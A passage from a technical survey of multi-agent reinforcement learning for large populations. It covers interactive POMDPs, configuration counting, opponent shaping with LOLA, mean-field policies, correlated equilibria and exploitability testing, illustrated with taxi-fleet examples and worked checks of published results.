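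If the rival is also modelling the driver, step 4 never ends. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this recursion by assigning agents levels. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, and a higher-level agent models the others as lower-level agents. With at most $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem takes on the order of $M^l$ single-agent POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about 1,000. Each POMDP is already hard to solve, and with an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable. According to *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), researchers have tested faster approximations only on simple games with discrete spaces.

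### Learning from predicted actions

*Interactive advantage actor-critic* (IA2C) uses the same kind of beliefs for reinforcement learning. Each agent has its own actor and critic. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, describe its training as follows:

1. The agent receives a public observation of the situation and a noisy private one of the others' actions.
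2. A belief filter updates the probability of each candidate model of each other agent.
3. For every other agent, the filter draws a model from these beliefs and then an action from the model. Call the predicted actions $\hat a$.
4. The critic estimates the advantage of the agent's own action $a$, where primes mark the next step:
$$A=r+\gamma Q(o',a',\hat a')-Q(o,a,\hat a)$$
5. The actor's parameters move in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid o)\,A$.

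A MADDPG critic normally gets the others' real actions from the trainer. IA2C replaces them with predictions, so competitors can train without sharing anything.

### From joint actions to configurations

Modelling every agent separately soon becomes impossible. With $N$ other agents, $k$ actions and $M$ candidate models of each agent, there are $k^N$ joint actions and $M^N$ combinations of models. In an anonymous game, the agent can instead track a *configuration*, which is the number of agents taking each action. The counting formula from earlier, $\binom{N+k-1}{k-1}$, gives only $\binom{12}{2}=66$ configurations for ten agents with three actions, compared with $3^{10}=59{,}049$ joint actions. If the agents come in types, the configuration records a separate count for each type. Five electric and five petrol cars, each with three actions, have $21\times21=441$ configurations.

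The agent still needs the probability of each configuration. It can calculate this by adding the other agents one at a time. Suppose three drivers go North with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Drivers added so far | None North | One North | Two North | Three North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | – |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

Each entry combines two from the row above. For example, two of the three drivers go North with probability $0.45\times0.8+0.50\times0.2=0.46$. The computation grows polynomially with the number of drivers as long as there are few actions, and each driver can have a different model.

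### Planning against a crowd

Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, used configurations to plan for a police force facing protests at three sites. The police have two riot-control troops to place, and each protest has a low, medium or high intensity. What happens depends on how many peaceful and disruptive protestors are at each site. Planning three steps ahead took the following times:

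| Protestors | With joint actions | With configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 3 | 38 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 223 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 2,480 seconds | 18 seconds |

The version that used counts produced plans of the same value as the version that didn't. Some of the saving came from ignoring irrelevant counts. For instance, two troops can calm any protest, so the number of protestors at a site with two troops doesn't matter. Sonu and colleagues also sampled the possible observations, which let them plan against more than 1,000 protestors in about 4.5 hours. But they planned only for the police, whose decisions affect every site, and the protestors followed controllers computed in advance. This is evidence that one important agent can plan against a crowd, which is much easier than finding good policies for the whole crowd.

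Modelling a sample of the crowd can be enough. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, borrow a formula from opinion polling. To estimate the share of $N$ agents taking each action to within $e$, an agent has to model at least

$$n=\frac{Nz^2}{N-1+z^2},\qquad z=\frac{t}{2e}$$

of them, where $t$ is about 2 for 95% confidence. For 50 agents and an error of 0.1, that means 34 models. For 1,000 agents it is about 90, and for a million still only about 100. The formula covers sampling error, so it doesn't help if the models predict the sampled agents badly.

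Eck and colleagues tested this on teams of 40 to 50 firefighters, who sometimes leave to refill their suppressant. Their planner earned more reward than two simpler methods in four of five scenarios and tied with the better of them in the other. Modelling fewer neighbours improved results in the four more complicated scenarios, because the planner could simulate more futures in the 5 or 20 seconds it had, but made results worse in the simplest scenario. The firefighters shared most of their rewards, so these tests provide little evidence about competition.

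### A hundred employees

The 2021 experiments by He and colleagues had 27 to 100 agents working for one organisation. Each agent chooses an action that benefits itself, one that benefits the group, or a compromise between the two. If too many choose the selfish action, the organisation's finances suffer. The agents can observe those finances only indirectly, through the volume of orders.

They adapted IA2C and MADDPG to use configurations, and compared these with versions that use the average action of an agent's neighbours, as in mean-field Q-learning. The learning algorithm affected only the speed, with IA2C usually faster. The final values for 100 agents were:

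| Who counts as a neighbour | Configurations | Average action of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 11,910 | 11,910 |
| Agents on either side in a circle | 11,910 | 9,960 |
| Adjacent agents in a lattice | 11,910 | 9,450 |
| Agents linked in a star | 11,910 | 6,120 |
| Agents linked in a tree | 11,910 | 6,000 |

The configuration methods always reached the optimal value, but the averaging methods needed 43% fewer training episodes.

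The table mainly shows that leaving out agents who matter worsens results, not that counts are better than averages. Rewards depended on everyone's actions in all five cases, but the averaging methods considered only neighbours. When everyone was a neighbour, the results were identical, as expected, because multiplying the average action by the number of agents gives the counts. He and colleagues compared the results with the organisation's best joint policy and didn't test whether an employee could gain by deviating.

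He, Doshi and Banerjee (2022), in *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability*, went further and replaced the separate beliefs with one belief about the whole population. The agent keeps a score $\alpha_a$ for each action $a$ and adds the number of agents it estimates took that action. It predicts the share of agents that will take action $a$ by dividing $\alpha_a$ by the sum of all the scores. A driver who starts with scores of 2 for North and 2 for South, then sees 6 drivers go North and 14 go South, predicts that $8/24$, or a third, will go North next time. He, Doshi and Banerjee show that these predictions become more accurate as the number of agents grows.

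The running scores caused problems early in training, when a few observations could change the predictions drastically. In *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems*, He, Doshi and Banerjee (2023) therefore trained a neural network to summarise the hidden situation and the other agents' likely actions together. This made learning faster and less erratic with up to 100 agents. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2024) also report that IA2C needs less data than prominent alternatives and is less affected by noise, also with at most 100 agents.

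By this point, the method no longer models individuals. It predicts the crowd, much like a mean-field method, but from one agent's noisy observations.

### Shaping what an opponent learns

The best-known shaping method is *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, derive for two agents. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of their policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their values. An ordinary learner takes a step of size $\delta$ in the direction $\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1$, as if the opponent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent does the following:

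1. It predicts the opponent's next learning step, $\Delta\theta_2=\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is the opponent's assumed step size.
2. It evaluates its own policy against the opponent *after* that step, $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$.
3. It works out how changing $\theta_1$ would change the opponent's step, and includes this in its update:

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2$$

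The last term multiplies how much the opponent's policy matters to the agent by how much the agent's policy changes what the opponent learns.

Take the ticket-inspection game from earlier, but with one dodger and one inspector. The inspector wins a point from the dodger if they choose the same zone and loses one otherwise. If $u$ and $v$ are now each one's probability of going North minus that of going South, their expected payoffs are $-uv$ and $uv$. Ordinary learners spiral outwards as before, and with $\delta=0.1$ each step multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by 1.01. For two LOLA agents, the updates are

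$$u\leftarrow u-\delta(v+\eta u),\qquad v\leftarrow v+\delta(u-\eta v)$$

With $\eta=1$, each step multiplies $u^2+v^2$ by 0.82, so they spiral inwards.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the same game, usually called matching pennies. With exact gradients, LOLA agents played the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, compared with 0% for ordinary learners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get $-1$ each and two defectors get $-2$ each. Ordinary learners averaged $-1.98$. LOLA agents averaged $-1.06$, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of this game, so here shaping led the agents to a better one.

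These agents had access to the opponent's parameters. In a harder game about collecting coins, LOLA agents with that access cooperated by collecting coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters from the opponent's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. As a result, LOLA can move away from stable solutions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that the derivatives are noisy and that LOLA considers only the opponent's next learning step. Newer methods avoid some of these problems by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as an environment to plan in.

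*Advantage Alignment* can handle more than two agents. In the version that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses, an agent favours actions that help the others when its own past actions turned out better than expected, and actions that hurt them when its past actions turned out worse. The formula sums over all the other agents with equal weight, so a trainer needs only the total. The calculation could therefore scale to a large fleet, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested opponent shaping with hundreds of self-interested agents.

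### How influence fades in a crowd

Shaping a thousand strangers would bring little benefit, even if it took little compute. Suppose there are $N$ dodgers and $N$ inspectors, and each person's payoff is an average over the other side. Compared with a game between one dodger and one inspector, each inspector's policy has $1/N$ of the effect on a dodger's payoff, and the dodger has $1/N$ of the effect on what that inspector learns. The benefit of shaping one inspector is therefore of order $1/N^2$, and the benefit of shaping all $N$ is of order $1/N$.

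| People on each side | Change in $u^2+v^2$ per step if everyone uses LOLA |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.820 |
| 10 | × 0.990 |
| 100 | × 1.008 |
| 1,000 | × 1.010 |

Beyond about 20 people on each side, LOLA no longer stops the spiral, and with 1,000 it makes almost no difference.

Predicting individuals also becomes less valuable as the fleet grows, though more slowly. If every driver in the two-zone city tosses a coin to choose a zone, a driver who knew all the results could go to the emptier one. That driver would gain about 0.12 in a fleet of ten but only 0.013 in a fleet of 1,000, where the average driver earns 0.5. Knowing what one particular driver will do would be worth far less.

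Predicting changes that affect the whole crowd remains useful even in a large fleet. If a concert makes South's share either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, knowing which share will occur is worth 0.1 regardless of fleet size. A driver should therefore try to predict the concert's effect on the crowd and ignore most individual drivers.

### Where individual models still pay

The argument assumes that each agent has about $1/N$ of the influence. This is false if some participants are large, like the company that owned 300 of the 1,000 cars in the flat-pay city. It makes sense for drivers to model such a company, and for the company to anticipate how drivers will respond. For an organised group of drivers, one model of the group's plan may be enough.

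The relevant $N$ can also be smaller than the fleet size. A driver who competes mostly with nine others at one taxi rank has about a tenth of the influence there, even in a city of 1,000 taxis.

Repeated encounters help only if agents can recognise each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 now and loses 1 at every later meeting if the other agent then refuses to cooperate. With a discount of 0.96 and the same partner at every step, the later losses add up to 24. With a random partner from 1,000 agents, the chance of meeting the same one at each step is 1 in 999, and the expected loss is only 0.024, so the threat doesn't deter defection. In a fully anonymous game, an agent can't target its punishment at the agent that defected.

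### A best response to a good model

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed I-POMDPs to find a best response to what an agent expects others to do. They point out that a game can have several equilibria, and that an equilibrium doesn't tell an agent what to do when others aren't following it. They left open when I-POMDP agents would reach an equilibrium.

Levels of reasoning show why they might not. In the flat-pay city, suppose level-1 drivers expect everyone else to choose at random. North would then pay 0.5 and South 0.2, so they all go North, where they earn nothing. Level-2 drivers expect everyone else to go North, so they all go South. Level-3 drivers expect everyone else to go South, so they all go North again. Each driver best-responds to their model of the others, but that model is wrong when everyone reasons at the same level.

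Equilibria that require random choices pose a further problem. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) notes that a POMDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, so I-POMDP planners can't compute an equilibrium that exists only in randomised policies. A large fleet can avoid randomness if 800 drivers always go North and 200 always go South. But drivers then earn the same in both zones, so either zone is a best response, and computing best responses doesn't determine which drivers go where.

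A prediction can also stop being right because people use it. Suppose an app correctly predicts that 80% of the fleet in the two-zone city will go South. The first driver to use it goes North and earns 0.8. If half the fleet uses it, 60% of drivers end up in the North, and the app's users earn 0.4 while everyone else averages 0.56. The advantage disappears once 37.5% of drivers use the app, unless its predictions account for its own users.

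## Running the policies without the central trainer

Once training ends, the critics and the coordinator are no longer available, and each driver has only a policy and whatever the driver's phone can observe. That is enough for an actor trained with MADDPG, because its only input is the agent's own observation. In LVMQ, each driver's network, $Q_i(\mu,x,a)$, also takes the whole population distribution as an input, so every driver in Verma and Varakantham's 111-zone city must receive the current share of the population in each zone. The platform could broadcast the same list to all drivers, but the fleet would then still depend on a central data feed.

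Verma and Varakantham's experiments don't test what happens if that feed fails. A neural network returns an action even when its inputs are out of date, so nobody may notice at first. Suppose drivers in the two-zone city decide once each morning whether to change zones, and moving costs 0.1. If 0.8 of the fleet starts in South, in equilibrium 31% of South's drivers move. South's share falls to 0.55, and drivers earn 0.45 whether they stay or move. The next morning only 0.6 of the fleet starts in South, but the app still shows 0.8. Again 31% of South's drivers move, although only 8% would have moved if the app had shown the correct figure. Each driver who moves earns 0.31 but would have earned 0.59 by staying.

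### When the local state isn't enough

If the trainer always started the fleet at 0.8, a policy that sees only the driver's zone makes the same mistake even when every feed works. No single probability of moving suits both mornings. A *population-dependent policy*, $\pi_t(a\mid x,\mu)$, can adjust this probability. It would move a South driver with probability $(\mu_S-0.55)/\mu_S$ whenever South's share, $\mu_S$, is above 0.55. A population-dependent policy that is an equilibrium from every starting distribution is called a *master policy*.

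Drivers in a large fleet need to know only their zone and the time, unless the starting distribution is unknown or a shock such as rain hits everyone at once (*common noise*). If the starting distribution is known and every driver can see the shocks, drivers can use the history of shocks instead of the head count and may not need the feed. This works because the starting distribution, the policy and the shocks together determine how a large fleet is spread across the zones.

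### Training for many starting points

Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the mirror descent method with the Munchausen term to master policies. The network takes the time, the agent's position and a histogram of the population. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The trainer runs the current policy from several starting distributions and records how the population evolves from each.
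2. It empties the replay buffer.
3. It collects experience from all the starting distributions in that one buffer, and trains the network on batches that mix them.
4. It converts the new Q-values into the next policy.

A network trained on one starting distribution after another tends to forget the earlier ones, which is why small replay buffers did worse in Wu and colleagues' tests. The buffer doesn't need data from earlier rounds because the Munchausen term already carries their Q-values forward.

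They trained on five starting distributions and measured exploitability on different ones:

| Task | Mirror descent without the distribution | Fictitious play with the distribution | Mirror descent with the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out in one room | 163.4 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| Spreading out in four rooms | 159.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| Beach with a bar | 61.7 | 40.1 | 22.1 |
| Staying near the population's average position | 0 | 22.8 | 8.2 |

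The first and last columns come from the same algorithm with and without the extra input, so comparing them isolates the input's effect. The input cut exploitability by 52% to 64% in the first three tasks but increased it in the fourth. Wu and colleagues suspect that the equilibrium in the fourth task hardly depends on the population, in which case the extra input only adds a source of error.

These policies are still far from equilibrium. In the one-room task, an agent in a perfectly spread population earns about 4.8 per step, so an exploitability of 78 equals about 16 steps of reward. Exploitability was also higher than on the training distributions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and too few examples. When they trained on 30 starting distributions instead of five, a network with two layers of 64 units didn't converge, so they used layers of 256 units instead.

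A follow-up, *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, adds the shocks up to the current step as an input, with zeros for later steps. In one test, the bar may close partway through the game. In another, a current pushes the whole population sideways. The trained agents gathered around their average position and drifted with the current instead of resisting it, which the model penalises. This matches the theory's prediction. The currents followed a couple of preset patterns, so the test provides little evidence of how the agents would handle shocks unlike those in training.

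### Estimating the crowd from partial counts

If nobody broadcasts the distribution, drivers can try to work it out together. Benjamin and Abate propose a method for agents who can count everyone in the zones they see and who know the size of the fleet, $N$:

1. Each agent counts the agents in every visible zone and marks the other zones as unknown.
2. Agents send these lists to neighbours within range and fill in their unknown zones from the lists they receive. They can repeat this for several rounds.
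3. Each agent subtracts the counted agents from $N$ and spreads the remainder evenly over the zones that are still unknown.
4. Dividing by $N$ gives the estimated shares.

Suppose 100 agents are spread over four zones, and one agent sees 30 agents in one zone and 20 in another. It splits the remaining 50 equally between the two unseen zones, so its estimate is (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25). If a neighbour then reports 45 agents in the third zone, the fourth must hold the last 5, and the estimate becomes exact.

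Sometimes an agent can see particular agents but can't be sure it has seen everyone in a zone. Agents then exchange lists of identifiers, to avoid counting anyone twice, and spread the unseen agents evenly over *all* the zones. With the same 30 and 20 sightings, the estimate would be 42.5, 32.5, 12.5 and 12.5 agents.

In both versions, agents share only counts, either their own or those received from others, and make their estimates only after this exchange. If they shared estimates, one agent's poor estimate could spread through the network.

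Benjamin and Abate tested the zone-counting version with 500 agents on a 10 × 10 grid and a single round of messages, on the tasks of evading a shark and pushing an object. Returns were almost the same as when agents received the true distribution, and were slightly lower only in the pushing task for agents with a short communication range. This is encouraging, but only the shorter ranges tested the method, because agents with the longest range could see the whole grid and so had exact estimates. The agents had also trained with estimates from the start. The experiment didn't test policies trained on the true distribution in a simulator and then run on estimates, which might do worse.

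The method assumes exact counts. If sensors are noisy, Benjamin and Abate suggest averaging neighbours' counts. Taxi drivers might also lie about their counts, since a driver who has found an empty zone gains by reporting it full. Benjamin and Abate also suggest replacing the even spread with a better prior, such as the previous step's estimate. For taxis, the distribution from training is an obvious choice. If it puts four times as many cars in the third zone as in the fourth, the estimate would place 40 of the 50 missing cars in the third zone and 10 in the fourth.

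### If the coordinator keeps giving advice

A platform may prefer to leave the coordinator on and keep sending suggestions. The fitting solution concept may then be the *correlated equilibrium* mentioned earlier, in which nobody gains by disobeying the coordinator if the others obey. Let $\rho$ be the known distribution from which the coordinator draws the policies $\pi=(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)$, of which agent $i$ sees only $\pi^i$. Let $u$ be any rule for disobeying, such as "if told to go South, go North, and otherwise obey". The advice is an approximate correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every rule $u$,

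$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}\big[J^i(u(\pi^i);\pi^{-i})-J^i(\pi^i;\pi^{-i})\big]\le\epsilon$$

In *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022) adapt this and a weaker version, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*, to very large populations. The weaker version uses the same inequality, but $u$ must return the same policy whatever the advice. The agent considers whether to play one policy "all the time instead of listening to recommendations", as Laurière and colleagues put it.

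Advice can pass the coarse test but fail the stricter one. Suppose the people who like crowds can go to one of two bars or stay at home. Their reward is the share of the population at the same bar, or 0 at home. An organiser tosses a coin to pick a bar, sends 90% of people there and tells the rest to stay at home. Obeying gives an average reward of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, while always going to the first bar gives 0.45, so the advice passes the coarse test. But someone told to stay at home would expect 0.45 from picking a bar at random, compared with 0 from obeying, so the advice fails the stricter test.

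Drivers normally see a suggestion before deciding whether to follow it, which calls for the stricter test. The coarse test would suit a service that drivers commit to for the day before seeing any advice. LVMQ doesn't train its coordinator to pass either test. In the depot example, the coordinator suggested South to every driver and relied on most of them ignoring the suggestion.

In the flat-pay city, advice can't make the revenue-maximising plan an equilibrium. If the coordinator sends a share $y$ of the fleet North, a driver who ignores the advice and goes North with probability 0.8 earns $(y-0.8)^2$ more on average than an obedient driver. This gain is positive unless $y=0.8$, so the only advice that passes even the coarse test is the ordinary equilibrium.

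Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026) note in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* that in other games, infinitely many coarse correlated equilibria can exist alongside a single ordinary equilibrium. They look for the one that best serves a goal the coordinator chooses. Their algorithm alternates between improving the recommendations and adjusting a penalty, which rises when some fixed deviation would benefit a player. After $n$ rounds, the error of the averaged recommendations is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The proof assumes that the best deviation is unique, but not that the game is monotone. Campi and colleagues tried the method on a flocking model and a game about cutting emissions.

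Keeping the coordinator on also makes some unsuccessful training runs usable. Muller and colleagues prove that mirror descent and a modified fictitious play reach approximate coarse correlated equilibria even without monotonicity. The equilibrium is the whole training history, not just the last policy. Each day, the coordinator would pick a past round at random and send out that round's policies. Without a coordinator, drivers couldn't agree on which round to replay. The guarantee covers only the coarse version because a driver who recognised the round from the policy it received could respond to it. A finite fleet of $N$ drivers adds the usual error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

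### What can change after training

**Leftover exploration.** In the LVMQ experiments, the rates of exploring and of following suggestions both decayed, but exploration was still at 0.05 when training stopped. As in the depot example, switching off the remaining exploration can let drivers gain slightly by deviating. A jump in the zone shares on the day the final policies go live, with no change in demand, is a sign of this.

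A trained policy should still sample its actions after exploration is turned off. If it sends each driver South with probability 0.51 and an engineer makes it always choose the most likely action, the whole fleet goes South.

**A different number of agents.** Verma and Varakantham ran LVMQ with 20, 100, 200 and 1,000 taxis. The variance in earnings was relatively high with 20, and they judge that about 200 are enough to treat each taxi's effect as negligible. These were separate training runs, so they don't show how a policy trained for 1,000 taxis would do with 200. Verma and Varakantham also say that LVMQ doesn't handle drivers who join or leave during the day.

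Wu and colleagues changed the population partway through a run by adding newcomers to 500 agents that were spreading out over a grid. The population still ended up evenly spread with 200 newcomers, but not with 2,500. They attribute the failure partly to the short time left in the run. In addition, the agents in training had always started in one area and spread out from there, so the network had not been trained on a second crowd appearing.

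A policy that takes *shares* as input can also fail to respond to a change in fleet size. Suppose half the fleet waits in a zone with 100 requests. Each waiting driver has a 50% chance of a trip if the city has 400 taxis and a 25% chance if it has 800, but the policy receives the same input in both cases. Earnings per driver then fall even though the zone shares still match those from training. Adding the fleet size as an input and varying it during training should help.

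**Changed demand.** There seems to be no test of these methods in which demand changes in a way that training left out. The closest is the bar that closes, but those agents had trained for the closure. Suppose South's flat pay in the flat-pay city rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The old policy keeps sending 0.8 of the fleet North to earn 0.2, although the new equilibrium share is 0.6. Observing the population distribution wouldn't help, because it hasn't changed. The change shows up in the rewards, as pay or waiting times in particular zones move away from their training values while the shares stay the same.

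**Agents that retrain.** If one driver retrains, that driver can gain at most the difference between the old policy's pay and the best response's pay, and barely affects anyone else. The sign of this is one driver earning more than others who work the same zones. If the whole fleet retrains every night on the previous day's pay, the drivers are independent learners again and their policies can start to cycle. The share of drivers in each zone then swings from day to day even though demand is steady. Freezing the policies for a few days should stop the swings, and letting only a random tenth of the drivers update each day should keep them small.

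## Measuring how far the policies are from equilibrium

Before a platform gives trained policies to its drivers, it can estimate how much a driver would gain by abandoning them. The test needs a simulator, and it works the same way for every training method:

1. Freeze the policies in the form that drivers will use, without a coordinator, leftover exploration or any observation that drivers won't have. Policies that randomise should keep doing so.
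2. Work out the population distribution that these policies produce at each step.
3. Hold those distributions fixed and find a best response for one agent.
4. Subtract the value of the agent's frozen policy from the value of the best response.

As Laurière and colleagues point out, none of this requires knowing the equilibrium. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, step 3 works backwards from the end of the game, where the remaining value is zero:

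$$V_t(x)=\max_a\Big[r(x,a,\mu_t)+\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,a,\mu_t)\,V_{t+1}(x')\Big]$$

With 20 zones, 5 actions and 20 steps, this takes about 40,000 multiplications, which is almost nothing for a computer.

Suppose the two-zone city runs for two steps, changing zones costs 0.7, and 0.8 of the fleet starts in South. The frozen policy sends every driver South with probability 0.8 at each step, so South always pays 0.2 and North always pays 0.8. In the second step, a driver in South should stay, because moving would earn only 0.1 after the cost of changing zones. In the first step, a driver in South should move, because earning 0.1 now and 0.8 later is better than earning 0.2 twice. Drivers who start in South can therefore earn 0.9, and those who start in North can earn 1.6 by staying. The average across the fleet is 1.04, compared with 0.192 under the frozen policy, so exploitability is 0.848.

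A deviator who considers only the current step would never leave South. That deviator would earn 0.64 on average, so the test would measure a gain of 0.448, about half the true gain.

### A weak deviator makes the policy look better

In a realistic simulator, a local state might include a car's position, battery level and hours on shift, which makes the best response too hard to compute exactly. The designer can instead train the deviator with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because freezing everyone else's policy leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. The learned policy can't have a higher expected return than the true best response. Apart from simulation noise, the measured gain is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and it is too low by the difference between the two policies' expected returns.

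*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measures how much of the available gain a learned deviator misses in two-player games where the exact answer is available. The deviator combines a neural network with a tree search that simulates possible continuations of the game. In Leduc poker, a very small card game, it found 86% of the available gain against a player who chooses at random. A version that stored its values in a table found over 99%.

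They also tested simple strategies in a much larger version of poker, and compared their deviator with *local best response*, an older method that searches a few moves ahead using a hand-written rule about poker. The gains, in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, were:

| Frozen strategy | Learned deviator | Local best response | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
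| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Choose at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Each method missed about a third of the gain against one of these strategies. The hand-written rule did well against the player who always calls because it happens to describe such a player. Since both numbers are lower bounds, a designer can run both methods and keep the larger number, which in this table is always within about 1% of the exact value. For a taxi fleet, a designer could similarly train several deviators with different algorithms and random seeds, and add a few fixed rules such as "always go to the airport".

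Laurière and colleagues describe a check that needs less computation because it tries only a finite list of policies, such as those from earlier rounds of training. It can miss a profitable deviation that training never found. For example, if no earlier policy sent drivers to the airport, the check won't show that the airport pays well.

Noise can also make the estimated gain from deviating too large. Suppose 20 candidate policies are no better than the frozen one, and the simulator estimates each one's earnings with a standard error of 0.01. The best-looking candidate will appear to gain about 0.019. The designer can avoid this bias by choosing the candidate on one set of runs and measuring its gain on another.

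Plotting the gain against the deviator's training time also helps, because the bound is probably loose if the gain is still rising when training stops. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training needed to exploit a policy is itself informative, since a policy with one obscure weakness is better than one that loses to everybody.

Playing trained policies against each other is a poor substitute for this test, as it was in the battlefield game. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a standard actor-critic method. It lost 0.72 per game to an agent trained with CFR+, an algorithm for finding equilibria. But a best response would have won about 2.4 per game from the A2C agent, slightly more than it would win from a player choosing at random.

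Learned deviators can also be part of training. *ApproxED* (2023) adjusts the players' strategies to reduce an approximate exploitability computed from learned best responses. It outperformed earlier methods on a range of continuous games. The final test then needs new deviators, because the policies have already adapted to the ones used in training.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Verma and Varakantham tested VMQ, and later LVMQ, on a packet-routing game with a known equilibrium. It has the same roads and groups as their multi-step traffic game, but agents choose a whole route at once. The A-to-B group chooses from A-B, A-C-D-B and A-D-B, and the E-to-F group from E-F, E-C-D-F and E-C-F. If $\phi$ is the traffic on a road, the roads cost:

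| AB | AC | AD | CD | DB | EC | CF | DF | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi+2$ | $\phi/2$ | $\phi$ | $3\phi$ | $\phi/3$ | $1/2$ | $\phi$ | $\phi/4$ | $\phi+1$ |

Give each group a mass of 1. The direct road A-B costs at least 2, so we can guess that nobody takes it and check afterwards. Let $p$ be the share of the A-to-B group going through C, let $q$ be the share of the E-to-F group on E-C-D-F, and let $e$ be the share on E-F. At equilibrium, all the routes a group uses cost the same:

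$$\tfrac p2+3(p+q)+\tfrac13=(1-p)+\tfrac13$$

$$1+e=\tfrac12+(1-e-q)$$

$$\tfrac12+3(p+q)+\tfrac q4=\tfrac12+(1-e-q)$$

The middle equation gives $e=\tfrac14-\tfrac q2$. Substituting this into the last one leaves $4p+5q=1$, while the top one simplifies to $9p+6q=2$. The solution is $p=4/21$, $q=1/21$ and $e=19/84$. In the order listed above, the routes' shares are

$$\big(0,\ \tfrac{4}{21},\ \tfrac{17}{21}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(\tfrac{19}{84},\ \tfrac{4}{84},\ \tfrac{61}{84}\big)$$

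Everyone in the A-to-B group has a cost of $8/7$, or about 1.14, so the guess about A-B was right. Everyone in the E-to-F group has a cost of $103/84$, or about 1.23.

Both papers give slightly different shares from these, such as 0.053 instead of 0.048 on E-C-D-F. At the papers' shares, an agent on E-C-D-F could still save about 0.01 by switching, so gains of that size are within the error of their reference solution.

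### Checking the published gains

For each method, Verma and Varakantham report an epsilon value, defined as the largest cost reduction an agent can get by changing its own policy. We can check LVMQ's value by hand. Its policies put 0.187 of the A-to-B group and 0.045 of the E-to-F group on the road from C to D, which costs $3\times0.232=0.696$. The route A-C-D-B costs 1.123 and A-D-B costs 1.146, so agents on A-D-B could save 0.023 by switching. In the other group, switching from E-C-F to E-C-D-F saves 0.024.

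The same calculation reproduces every gain in the 2022 table to within 0.001. We calculated the last column, which isn't in the paper, from the published shares. It gives the average gain over all agents in both groups.

| Method | Shares, A to B | Shares, E to F | Largest gain (reported) | Average gain (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVMQ | 0, 0.187, 0.813 | 0.224, 0.045, 0.731 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
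| MFQ | 0, 0.171, 0.829 | 0.210, 0.040, 0.750 | 0.110 | 0.093 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0, 0.219, 0.781 | 0.215, 0.048, 0.737 | 0.129 | 0.025 |
| MADDPG | 0, 0.170, 0.830 | 0.201, 0.035, 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.115 |
| NFSP | 0, 0.122, 0.878 | 0.005, 0.148, 0.847 | 0.342 | 0.173 |

LVMQ performs best on both measures. Its largest gain is about 2% of the cost of a trip, compared with 25% for NFSP. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that LVMQ's policies are close to an equilibrium, although the game has only one step.

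However, both papers state that each group has a mass of 0.5, which doesn't match the published gains. With half the traffic, LVMQ's largest gain would be 0.258 and NFSP's would be 0.079. The papers' equilibrium costs also require a mass of 1, so the stated mass is probably an error in the text.

With a mass of 0.5, the equilibrium shares would be $(0, 0.123, 0.877)$ and $(0, 0.148, 0.852)$. NFSP's shares are within 0.005 of these on all six routes. This may be a coincidence, but if NFSP was somehow trained with half the traffic, it solved the game it trained on almost perfectly, and the table tests its policies on a different game. Only the code could settle this. Until someone checks it, NFSP's last place is weak evidence against the method.

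The table also shows that nearly correct shares don't guarantee a small gain. MFQ's shares are all within 0.025 of the equilibrium, yet an agent could save 0.110, because the cost of the road from C to D rises three times as fast as its traffic.

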